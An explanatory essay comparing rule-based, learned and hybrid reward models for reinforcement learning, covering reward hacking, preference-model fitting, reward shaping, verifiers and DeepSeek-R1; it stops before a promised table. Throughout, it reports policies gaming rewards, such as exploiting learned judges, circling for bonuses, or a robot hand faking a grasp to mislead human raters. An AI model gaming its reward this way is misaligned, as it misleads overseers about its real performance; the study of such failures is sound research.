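# Rule-based, learned and hybrid reward models: interpretability, control and misspecification in AI alignment

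## What a reward is, and three ways to build one

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its outputs. A separate procedure gives each output a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less probable. Researchers call the system being trained the policy, because mathematically it is a rule for choosing outputs or actions. For a driving program, the actions are steering and braking. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats each token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model generates as an action. In the simplest arrangement it describes, the model receives a single reward when the answer is complete.

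The scoring has to be automatic because training produces too many answers for people to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one training run that lasted 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. People therefore have to put their judgement into a scoring procedure beforehand.

Designers can build a reward in three ways. A rule-based reward, also called a handcrafted reward, is a score based on criteria that people wrote down explicitly, such as whether the final answer matches the answer key or whether the car has hit anything. A learned reward model is a second neural network that designers fit to human or AI judgements of sample outputs so that it can score new ones. A hybrid reward uses both written criteria and a learned model. Policy-gradient methods, which most language-model training uses, work with any reward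 function, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

### The intended objective and its stand-in

The intended objective is what the designers want from the policy. Training never has full access to it, so it uses a proxy reward instead. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "proxy" to trained reward models, rule-based checks and language-model judges. This broad usage is the right starting point because even a hand-written reward is not the intended objective itself.

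A proxy can differ from the intended objective without changing which answer is best, for example by doubling every score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, therefore call a proxy misspecified when it fails to preserve the intended objective's ranking. We can check for this without knowing the intended objective in full, because people often agree on which of two outcomes is better. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used published driving rewards to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both totals, seven gave the crash the higher score.

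Reward hacking is what happens when a policy gains proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended objective. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) open with the example of a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. They define a proxy as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average proxy score while lowering the average score on the intended objective. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would value these outcomes at 1 and 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen.

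Skalse and colleagues show that when a policy may choose actions with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are a constant score and a score that ranks all policies exactly as the intended objective does. Policies are scored on their average outcome, so a proxy has to agree with the intended objective about gambles between outcomes as well as about the outcomes themselves. But they call their definition conservative, because a proxy counts as hackable if some change of policy would raise its score while doing worse on the intended objective. The definition leaves open whether training would ever find that change, or how much worse the policy would do.

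Other researchers define reward hacking differently. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. They call it hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy, a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy can easily be hackable under Skalse's definition but not under Laidlaw's. For programming tasks, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) counts a solution as a hack when it scores high on the tests used in training and low on a separate set of "gold" tests.

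Experimenters also get around the inaccessible objective by holding back a second score. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote a set of small grid-world puzzles as text and gave each a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Before any training on the puzzles, language models scored well on the visible reward and poorly on the hidden objective. Training on the visible reward widened the gap.

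A related failure is over-optimisation, which means training past the point where the intended objective starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising. Before that point, the two often rise together. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), over-optimisation against a learned reward model can end in nonsensical text.

### Three formulas

Learned rewards usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into a forecast of which output a person will choose. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two answers, and $r$ for the score:

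$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The larger the gap between the scores, the more likely the person is to pick the option with the higher score. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Designers fit the model by adjusting its scores until its predictions match people's choices.

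The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the forecast unchanged. A learned score therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 1.0 does not mean "acceptable" or "correct", unlike a 1 from a rule that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

The second formula is the objective that training maximises:

$$\text{expected reward} \;-\; \beta \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

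Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average, over the answers $\pi$ now gives, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. The policy should score as high as it can without moving too far from where it began. According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of output on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

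The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. A smaller $\beta$ therefore makes differences in reward matter more. If two answers start out equally probable and one scores a point higher, that answer ends up about 7 times as probable as the other with $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as probable with $\beta = 0.1$. In the second case, the policy almost always chooses the higher-scoring answer over the other, even if the extra point is an error in the reward.

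Projects apply this penalty differently. DeepSeek set the coefficient at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured distance from a recent copy rather than the original. Some recent projects drop the penalty for rule-based rewards. Ackermann and colleagues consider dropping it risky when the reward comes from a learned model or a language-model judge.

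The third formula converts raw rewards into a training signal. In group-relative methods the policy answers the same question several times, and each answer $i$ receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

The standard deviation is a measure of spread, so the advantage states how far an answer stands above or below its siblings, in units of how much they differ. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58; training makes the first kind more probable and the second kind less. If all sixteen earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the policy nothing. (Implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) add a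 small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

Dividing by the spread also removes the effect of the rewards' units, so multiplying every reward by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. Ackermann and colleagues use a variant without this division. If a designer adds several rewards together before computing the advantage, the scale of each one matters again because it determines how much that reward counts relative to the others.

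### What "rule-based or learned" leaves out

Designers make three choices when they build a reward, although the usual labels suggest only one: who chooses the criteria, what measures them, and who sets the weights between them. Each can be answered differently. Knox and colleagues divide the design of a driving reward in a similar way. Someone must list everything that matters about a drive, put each item into numbers, and combine the numbers into one. In practice, some projects do treat these choices separately. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, cites projects that learned the whole reward from recordings of expert drivers, and others that learned only the weights.

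| Reward | Who chose the criteria? | What measures them? | Who set the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test for a program | The author of the test | Running the program | The author, often by requiring every test to pass |
| Hand-written driving reward | The designers | Readings from a simulator | The designers, usually by trial and error |
| Preference model | Mostly the people or models that compared outputs | A neural network | No one directly; they come out of the fitting |
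| Rubric scored by a language model | The author of the rubric | A language model | The author, or the language model if it gives one overall mark |
| Weighted sum of a checker and a preference model | The designers for the checker, the judges for the model | A program and a neural network | The designers between the two parts; the fitting inside the model |

The purest rule-based reward is a unit test, a small program that runs another program and checks its result. A unit test is a kind of verifier, a check that accepts or rejects an output.

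The driving reward looks just as explicit. Knox and colleagues reproduce the one published with CARLA, an open driving simulator. It is a weighted sum of five changes from one time step to the next. Progress towards the goal, in metres, has a weight of 1, and speed, in kilometres per hour, has a weight of 0.05. The other three are penalties, with weights of 0.00002 for collision damage and 2 each for overlap with the sidewalk and with the opposite lane. A car that moves wholly onto the sidewalk therefore loses two points, as much as it gains from two metres of progress. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards had adjusted the weights or the terms by trial and error until the trained car drove to their satisfaction. The 2024 review finds no intuitive guidelines for doing it better. People write such weights by hand, but they fit them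 to observed behaviour, much as an algorithm fits a model. The weights can also be wrong even when the terms are right. A classification cited in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists misweighting as one type of misspecification, alongside ontological and scope errors.

With a preference model, the criteria stay mostly unstated. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of the task and asked them to compare video clips a second or two long. This is useful because people can recognise a good backflip without being able to write down what makes it good. But learned models can have written criteria too. DeepSeek trained its safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe according to guidelines fixed beforehand, so the network learned to apply criteria that people had written. For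 DeepSeek's helpfulness model, another language model, rather than people, judged the 66,000 pairs of responses.

Rubrics cause the most confusion. A rubric is a list of written criteria for one prompt or task, and a grader is a language model used to check whether an output meets them. The criteria may be as plain as "gives the correct result" or as loose as "reasons clearly". Either way, people can read the list, but a trained network decides what satisfies it, so rules scored by a language model are already partly learned. This can matter a lot even for a plain criterion. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics with a somewhat larger model as judge, and gave the judge the correct answers. The small model still learned to exploit the judge, and its true accuracy collapsed. Both models were tiny by current standards (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters), so the run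 shows that this failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often it would happen with a strong grader.

A hybrid is usually a weighted sum. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a rule-based reward for reasoning tasks, a learned reward for general requests and a score for the share of words in the intended language. They wrote the sum without coefficients, which gives every term a weight of one, so each term's influence depends on its scale.

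### Four points of comparison

Arguments for and against each kind of reward depend on four properties. People use the terms for them loosely, so each term needs a definition that can be tested by experiment.

Interpretability is how well a person who studies the reward can predict which of two outputs will score higher. Researchers can measure it by showing people the rule, or the inspectable parts of a learned model, then giving them unseen pairs of outputs and counting their correct predictions. Predicting what the policy will do after training is a separate, harder test.

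Controllability is how reliably an edit to the reward produces the behaviour change the designer wanted, and no other change. A designer can test this by changing one criterion, weight or batch of training comparisons, retraining from the same starting point, and measuring both the target behaviour and a list of behaviours that should have stayed the same.

Scalability is the range of tasks on which a reward gives useful scores, relative to the human work required. To measure it, one would take a broad sample of tasks, find the share on which the reward separates good outputs from bad, and record the hours people spent on each task. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, needed about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot a new behaviour such as a backflip.

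Sensitivity to misspecification is how much of the intended objective is lost for a given error in the reward and a given amount of training. The definition includes the amount of training because an error in how the reward scores certain outputs does no harm until training makes the policy likely to produce them. To measure sensitivity, an experimenter can add a known error to the reward, train policies to several KL divergences from the starting model, and grade them on a measure that was not used in training.

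### An invented example

The example below and its numbers are made up. A user asks for the maximum daily dose of a medicine, and the policy produces four answers. The rule-based reward has one criterion, "states the correct maximum dose", and returns 1 or 0. The learned reward model returns a score on its own scale.

| Answer | Content | Rule | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct and curt | 1 | 0.2 |
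| B | Correct and friendly | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | Wrong and very friendly | 0 | 2.6 |
| D | A refusal | 0 | −1.0 |

The rule ties A and B for first place and C and D for last. The learned model ranks them C, B, A, D.

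## The case for written rules

Supporters of written rewards argue that designers should use them wherever they can write down what counts as success, and use other methods only for the rest. Their reasons are that anyone can read a written reward, that it gives the same output the same score every time, that it takes little compute to run, and that it has no learned parameters for a policy to exploit. How far these reasons hold depends on how such rewards work. The oldest examples come from robotics and games.

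### Task terms, penalties and hints

In control tasks, designers usually write the reward as a task term minus weighted penalties:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - w_1 c_1 - w_2 c_2 - \dots$$

For a walking robot, the task term might measure how closely its speed matches the commanded speed, while the costs $c_1, c_2, \dots$ cover energy use and falls. The weights set how much of one term is worth trading for another. If a metre of progress adds 1 to the reward and a fall subtracts 10, the best policy will let the robot fall whenever falling gains more than ten metres.

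The task term often comes too late for an agent to learn from it. A robot rewarded only for reaching the far side of a building may wander for thousands of attempts before it gets there. Designers therefore add small bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping, but these bonuses can backfire. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When the rider received a bonus for approaching the goal and no matching penalty for moving away, it learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on every lap.

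Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe from this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes a reward worth slightly less for each step it is delayed. An ordinary bonus rewards the agent for being in a good state, while a potential-based bonus rewards it for reaching a better one, a contrast *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws for control tasks. The potential-based bonus also subtracts reward when the state gets worse.

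Over a whole run, these payments cancel. The first three, with their discounts, add up like this:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In this telescoping sum, every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so after $T$ steps only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains. The first term shrinks towards zero in a long run, and in a run that ends it is exactly zero if the designer gives the final state a potential of zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The hint therefore shifts every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

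A made-up example shows the difference. A robot starts at A, can move between A and B, and can step from B to the goal, which ends the run and gives a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9. The ordinary bonus adds 0.5 for each move from A to B. In the potential-based version, B has a potential of 0.5 and A and the goal have 0, so moving from A to B adds 0.45 and leaving B in either direction subtracts 0.5.

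| Route | Task reward only | With the ordinary bonus | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B to the goal | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Back and forth between A and B for ever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

With the ordinary bonus, the robot earns more by pacing back and forth than by reaching the goal. The potential-based bonus removes this advantage because each round trip earns 0.45 and then loses 0.5 one step later, which is also 0.45 after discounting. The totals match those of the task reward alone, but the robot now gets a positive signal on its first move in the right direction, long before it first reaches the goal.

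Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. They traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to bonuses of the wrong form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later extended the result to the full set of reward changes that leave optimal policies unchanged.

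The guarantee covers only the best policy, and real training may stop well short of it. It also preserves whatever the task term rewards, so if that term is misspecified, the shaped reward has the same wrong optimum.

Some tasks also depend on the order of events, which a score for the current state cannot capture. For example, a courier robot should collect a parcel, then deliver it, and stay out of a restricted corridor throughout. A reward machine handles this with a small flowchart that a person can read. It starts in the box "no parcel", moves to "carrying" when the robot picks the parcel up, and gives a reward of 1 on delivery. If the robot enters the corridor at any point, the machine moves to a box that never gives a reward. Designers can also write the requirement as a readable formula in temporal logic, whose operators include "eventually" and "always", and have software turn the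 formula into the flowchart.

### How a verifier scores an answer

In language-model training, the task term is usually a verifier's output. Pan and colleagues set it to a fixed amount $\alpha$ for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and use it in place of a learned score in the KL-penalised objective. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) contrasts this method, in which a program gives the score, with preference tuning, in which a learned judge does. The program might run a unit test, check for an exact match or compute an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with a reference answer.

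A mathematics verifier extracts the answer, normalises it and compares it with the reference. For example, if the question asks for the probability that two dice add up to seven, the verifier compares the normalised answer with 1/6.

The checker must first extract the final answer, because the policy may write several pages of reasoning and "1/6" may turn up in an abandoned attempt. Designers therefore require the final answer in a fixed place, typically inside a box command in the typesetting language LaTeX. Ackermann and colleagues explain that this lets the checker distinguish a final answer from the same number appearing earlier in the reasoning. If any matching box counted, a policy could box every plausible number, so a well-designed extractor reads only the last box.

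Normalising removes differences that do not matter. The program strips spaces and dollar signs and rewrites LaTeX's fraction command as an ordinary slash. It may also drop units, which is harmless here but not when the question asks for a length in centimetres and the policy answers in metres.

Comparison can be a plain match between two strings of characters. A better checker reads both as mathematical expressions, subtracts one from the other and tests whether the result is zero. These invented answers show why the details matter:

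| What the policy put in the box | Plain text match | Match after algebra |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 6/36 | Rejected | Accepted |
| 0.1667 | Rejected | Depends on the rounding allowed |
| one in six | Rejected | Rejected, unless the program can parse words |

All four answers are reasonable, so a rejection in the lower rows is a false negative. Ackermann and colleagues write that designers sometimes use a language model for the comparison instead, partly because an answer can be written in many equivalent ways.

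To score a program, the verifier runs it on prepared inputs and checks the output. The quality of the reward depends on those inputs, which take work to write well. *DeepSeek-R1* describes building tests for 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that do not publish their test cases. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated candidate tests, including inputs large enough to make slow solutions run out of time. The developers used known correct solutions to remove faulty tests, then kept tests that caught known incorrect solutions. A language model therefore helped write these rules, but people can read each finished test, and the tests do not change as the policy trains.

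Format checks are even simpler. A few lines of code can confirm that the reasoning sits between an opening and a closing marker and that an answer follows. These checks keep the output in a format the extractor can handle, but they don't measure the quality of the reasoning.

Most verifiers give either full reward or none, which brings back the sparse-reward problem that shaping was meant to solve. If a policy has a 1% chance of solving a question and makes 16 attempts, all 16 fail about 85% of the time, leaving no difference in correctness to learn from. Pan and colleagues consider such sparse signals the main weakness of rule-based rewards and link them to unstable training early on, when the policy rarely gets anything fully right.

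### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known example supporting written rules in language models is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental predecessor of DeepSeek-R1. The developers trained it from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked solutions. Its reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy score and a format score. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an accuracy score of 1 for a mathematical answer that matches the reference and 0 for one that does not. If the format score has the same range, a wrong answer in the right format gets half the maximum reward. This matters mostly early in training, because once all the answers to a question have the right format, their format scores are equal and cancel out of the advantage, which then depends only on correctness.

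On the AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, the policy's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run. Taking the most common of many answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. These were strong results in January 2025, and they came from a reward simple enough for people to write on an index card. The reward alone was not enough, however. The developers had tried the same approach on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on this competition. They credit the eventual success to a base model that already had the potential, combined with hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation.

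They kept neural reward models out of the reasoning tasks because, in their experience, policies learn to hack such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the models to keep up also takes substantial computation and complicates the rest of the process. They had tried a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution rather than the final answer, but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

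The final DeepSeek-R1 did use learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. The developers introduced them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because more steps risked reward hacking. As an example, they published a run in which the helpfulness model's score kept rising while the policy's performance on programming contests fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, offers another explanation, that rules come first because early reasoning skills are fragile and learned preferences become workable only once those skills are solid. The two explanations are compatible, but only DeepSeek's is supported by a published curve.

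The curve does not fully justify DeepSeek's approach to reasoning tasks. It shows a policy exploiting a model of helpfulness, with performance suffering in programming, which that model was never meant to judge. This is a good reason to limit training on that reward, but it is weaker evidence about a learned model trained to recognise correct mathematics. The developers also use a neural network to judge some reasoning themselves. When choosing examples for supervised training, they let DeepSeek-V3 compare some answers with the correct ones, and they describe this method as robust for short, well-defined answers.

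### The argument, premise by premise

The case for rules begins with the claim that a policy trying millions of answers will come across some of the reward's mistakes, and that training will reinforce the answers that score higher because of them. Designers should therefore want a reward whose mistakes are few and easy for people to find.

Supporters also argue that people can find mistakes in a rule by reading it. Anyone who reads the mathematics verifier can see that it drops units, and can check before training whether any question depends on them. No one can inspect billions of network weights this way. The premise holds for the reward itself, though not for the policy trained on it.

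A written rule also gives the same output the same score each time, so another team can repeat the run, and anyone who disputes a score can trace it to a line of code. This repeatability is a real advantage over language-model judges whose verdicts vary between calls and over reward models that designers retrain midway, but only a slight one over an unchanged reward model, which also gives the same text essentially the same score. Unit tests are not perfectly repeatable either, because a program that meets the time limit on one machine can exceed it on another.

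Written rules also save memory and labour during training. Checking an answer takes no graphics-card memory, and nobody has to label outputs. The checks can be slow, however, and DeepSeek's developers ran them in parallel with other work. Someone also has to supply reference answers or tests beforehand, and DeepSeek's training set needed them for about 80,000 mathematics, programming, science and logic questions. Rules take little effort to set up for school mathematics and programming contests, partly because teachers and contest organisers have already written many of the answers and tests.

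I think the strongest point in favour of rules is that they have no learned parameters. Designers fit a learned reward model to a sample of outputs, and training then pushes the policy towards outputs unlike that sample. Pan and colleagues describe the result as a reward model that has to extrapolate rather than interpolate. Comparing an answer with 1/6 involves no sample, so the comparison is as accurate at step 10,000 as at step 1. However, a policy can exploit a missing test as surely as a badly fitted weight, and researchers have measured both errors and gaming in verifiers.

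Pan and colleagues present an optimistic view of rule-based rewards in a table that compares kinds of reward. They rate rule-based rewards "low" for hacking risk and annotation cost, and "high" for interpretability and scalability, which includes not having to retrain the rule as the policy improves. Rules get only "medium" for the range of tasks they can cover, because they need answers that a program can check. Learned reward models get "medium" for hacking risk. The ratings summarize a literature search that ended in April 2025 and don't come from a common experiment, so they reflect what supporters believe without establishing whether it is true.

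### What a rule leaves out

The main objection to written rules is that they score only what they cover. In the medicine example, the one-line rule gives the very friendly answer with the wrong dose the same score as the refusal, although that dose could kill someone.

Training on a written rule can change behaviour that the rule doesn't cover. In the ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective, two answers with equal reward keep the relative odds they had in the starting model, so the policy inherits that model's habits in anything the rule doesn't score. Training can also strengthen a habit nobody chose if answers that share it happen to be correct more often. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for correctness and format, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 53.6 on ArenaHard, two tests in which a GPT-4 model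 compares open-ended answers. The finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.6 and 92.3 after further training that included ordinary requests and learned rewards.

The first part of supporters' reply is to narrow the task until a program can check the answers. *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, excluded mathematical proofs from the training set because their correctness is hard to determine, and kept questions whose answer is a number, an expression or an equation. Its science questions were all multiple choice, with four to eight options.

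Restricting training to checkable questions means the policy trains on a narrower task than the one people care about. A random guess on a multiple-choice question earns full reward between one time in eight and one time in four, and faulty reasoning can still produce a correct final number. Skills learned on checkable questions may carry over to other questions, but the verifier cannot test whether they do.

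The second part is to add rules as gaps appear. For the medicine question, a designer could deduct a point for stating a wrong dose, which would put the refusal above the dangerous answer. The DeepSeek developers similarly addressed mixed languages by adding a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. When they tested it on a model with 7 billion parameters, the model's language stayed consistent during training, whereas it had become steadily less consistent without the reward. Mathematics scores stayed about the same and programming scores fell slightly, a loss the developers accepted to keep the output readable.

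The method worked here because its requirements were met: someone noticed the problem, counting words could detect it, and the developers could measure the fix's downside. Tone, tact and good judgement are harder to count. The DeepSeek developers acknowledge that a dependable reward is difficult to build for writing. For tasks without a reliable signal, they used human annotation to create supervised examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

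## The case for rewards learned from human judgement

Supporters of learned rewards point out that people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to define it. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A written reward for either task would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, which is hard to specify. Yet almost anyone can watch two attempts at scrambling an egg and pick the better one. Supporters conclude that designers should collect such judgements and infer the reward from them. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) write in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that for complex real-world problems, "we cannot rely on manually specified reward functions".

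A learned reward model needs human judgements on only a small sample of behaviour. People could instead demonstrate the task or score every attempt, but nobody can easily demonstrate a good gait for a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours, and a training run can produce thousands of hours of behaviour to score. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people reviewed about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour, according to DeepMind's blog post *Learning through human feedback*. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

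### How designers fit a preference model

The designer samples two answers to the same prompt, or two short clips of a robot, and asks a person which is better. After collecting many such choices, the designer trains a network to predict them. For language models this network is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, which Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, call a discriminative reward model. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which for one pair is

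$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen answer preferred to rejected answer})$$

The loss is near zero when the network gave the person's choice a high probability, and large when it did not.

Take the two correct answers from the medicine example, the friendly one (B) with a score of 1.0 and the curt one (A) with 0.2. The gap of 0.8 gives B a probability of 0.69. If the person picks B, the loss is 0.37, and its slope with respect to each score is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 in size. Suppose for simplicity that a gradient step could move the scores directly, with a step size of 1:

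| Person's choice | Forecast for that choice | Loss | New score of B | New score of A | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.31 | −0.11 | 0.81 |
| A | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

A choice changes the scores more when the network gave it a lower probability, and here an improbable choice reverses the ranking. If 69 out of 100 people pick B, the changes from their choices cancel those from the other 31, and the gap stays at 0.8. The fitted gap therefore reflects how much people agree.

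In reality, a training step changes the weights the network uses to score every answer. If warmth is the main difference the network can detect between B and A, the step raises the scores of warm answers in general. That includes C, the very friendly answer with the wrong dose, even though nobody has compared it with another answer. This generalization lets a model score millions of outputs after training on a few thousand choices, but it can also lead the model to give C the highest score.

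Christiano and colleagues built on this method by scoring each clip as the sum of the network's rewards over its time steps, so that judgements about whole clips taught the network a reward for each step. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability that a person will prefer either clip at 95% and limits how much one careless answer can change the learned rewards. They asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. Predicting comparisons also worked much better than predicting scores on the robotics tasks, though neither method was consistently better on Atari games.

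They also found that they had to keep collecting comparisons while the policy trained. When they collected all of them at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. DeepMind's explanation is that the agent kept exploring, so the network had to predict rewards for situations on which it had received no feedback, and sometimes overestimated them.

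### The backflip experiment

The original test of a learned reward against a hand-written one used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Christiano and colleagues taught it to backflip, land upright and repeat with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. In that time, the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

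The same post describes a reward that members of the team spent two hours writing by hand. It also produced a flip, though they call the result "a lot less elegant". Their formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with height, the work the joints are doing and, slightly, backward movement. It has no term for how the flip looks or how the robot lands.

Learning the reward took about half as much human time as writing the rule, and it produced a flip the researchers preferred. This is weak evidence, because it covers one task and one attempt by each method, and the same team built the learning method, wrote the rule, gave the feedback and judged which flip was more elegant. Another afternoon's work on the rule might have produced an equally good flip.

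The team's tests on tasks with known rewards are a better guide. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained on about 700 human comparisons nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. On one of them, a four-legged robot called Ant, human feedback worked significantly better than artificial comparisons computed from the true reward. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped more than the upright bonus in the hand-written reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, human feedback beat the standard training method on the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, but the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, where short clips can be confusing to judge.

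Rewards learned from human judgement depend on people recognising good behaviour, which they can do only when they can see what matters about it. In another test, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked like it was grasping. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

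### Preference models since 2017

Many newer reward models are generative, meaning they are language models that write a critique of the answers and then give a verdict. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, contrast this with the single opaque number that a conventional model returns. Designers can take the verdict from the text or, as Zhong and colleagues describe, use the probability the model gives to the word that names the winner. *CE-RM* (2026) presents a model that writes criteria for the question, then an analysis, then a score for one answer.

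A sensible-looking critique can still accompany a verdict reached for other reasons, so researchers have begun to grade the critiques as well. In *EnGRICH* (2026), GPT-5.5 turns a person's written feedback on two answers into a checklist, with three to seven items in the cases that count. The researchers then match the claims in the reward model's critique to the checklist, one to one, and compute

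$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{matches}}{\text{claims in the critique} + \text{items on the checklist}}$$

A critique with five claims, three of which fully match a four-item checklist, scores 6/9, or 0.67. Padding and leaving out something the person cared about both lower the score. The test measures agreement with people's stated reasons, which may not be the reasons that produced the verdict.

Critiques also bring a practical problem. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports that generative models do much worse when they score answers one at a time than when they pick the best of several, because they often give two answers the same mark. In group-relative training, tied marks carry no signal. Pairwise comparison reduces the ties, but ranking 16 answers by comparing every pair takes 120 verdicts instead of 16 scores.

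Better data has greatly improved the plain Bradley-Terry model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs, selected 26 million, and trained eight models using only the loss described above. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9 over seven benchmarks, compared with 70.4 for GPT-4o and 70.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. Their 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3 averaged 79.3. It scored 78.2 on RewardBench 2, where, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), each case has one good answer and three bad ones, except in a subset about ties. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, so these figures do not show how such reward models compare with a 2026 frontier model as a judge.

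The clearest gains are on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can tell content from style. In its hard cases the wrong answer has the more elaborate presentation, and a coin flip would score 50. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists these results for three models built on the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama:

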